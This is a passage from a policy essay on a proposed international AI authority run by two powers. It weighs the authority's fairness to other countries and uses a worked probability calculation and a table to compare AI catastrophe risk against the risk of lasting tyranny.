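Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power already lies, and they would offer ordinary members security and access to permitted AI. The NPT offers some support for their view. Almost every country has joined it, even though it allows only five members to have nuclear weapons. But the other members got something in return, including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

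Supporters can also point out that people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote on what American and Chinese companies build now, although an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them just as much. For them, a council of two governments may be better than a few company boards. Still, the lack of a vote now doesn't justify a council that rules them without asking. A fairer treaty would give them a say in what the companies build and in how the council governs.

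Bostrom's argument helps little here because it concerns survival rather than fairness. He acknowledges that, under his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough. He also says that people may see a global body as less legitimate than their own government because it is further from them, and that it may drift from the public interest.

The rivalry between the two council members would give other countries some protection, because neither could easily use the authority to rule the world while the other could block it. But the two members could agree to protect their own companies at everyone else's expense. One remedy would be to give other states a vote on some decisions, such as how inspectors treat small countries or when the halt ends. Each extra vote, however, would slow the authority and give more governments a chance to obstruct it.

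### Weighing one danger against the other

Suppose that unregulated AI development carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that an authority would halve this to 5 percent but add a 3 percent chance of lasting tyranny. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92 percent, so the total risk falls from 10 percent to about 8. If the authority adds a 6 percent chance of tyranny instead, the total risk rises to about 11 percent. The authority lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about a 5.3 percent chance of tyranny.

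The same calculation gives other limits when the original danger is larger or smaller, or when the authority is less effective.

| Chance of catastrophe without an authority | Most tyranny risk it can add if it halves the danger | Most it can add if it cuts the danger by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

We don't have the evidence to settle any of these numbers, since nobody has built a superintelligence or run an authority of this kind. Caplan's 5 percent covers every route to a totalitarian world over a thousand years, so we can't use it as an estimate of the extra danger from an AI agency. Hanson warns that it may be very hard to weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less.

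The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Two people might agree completely about how dangerous the authority is but disagree about whether to accept it, because they differ on the danger from AI. Someone who puts that danger at 1 percent should reject an authority that adds even a 1 percent chance of tyranny, while someone who puts it at 25 percent could accept a much higher chance.

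The sum also leaves out the possibility that the race itself could end in tyranny, as Scher and colleagues argue. If it could, only the authority's net effect on the risk of tyranny should count. An authority that carried a 3 percent chance of tyranny but removed a 4 percent chance that a company would seize power would reduce the risk of tyranny as well as extinction. People may also disagree about whether a tyranny that could one day fall is as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks it half as bad would treat a 6 percent chance of tyranny like a 3 percent chance of extinction. The lost medicines would have to be counted separately.

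Governments can affect the risk of tyranny through the treaty's design. For example, they could make the inspectors' powers expire every five years unless the members renewed them. Officials would then find it harder to keep powers that were no longer needed, but any country that wanted to restart the race would have a date to prepare for.
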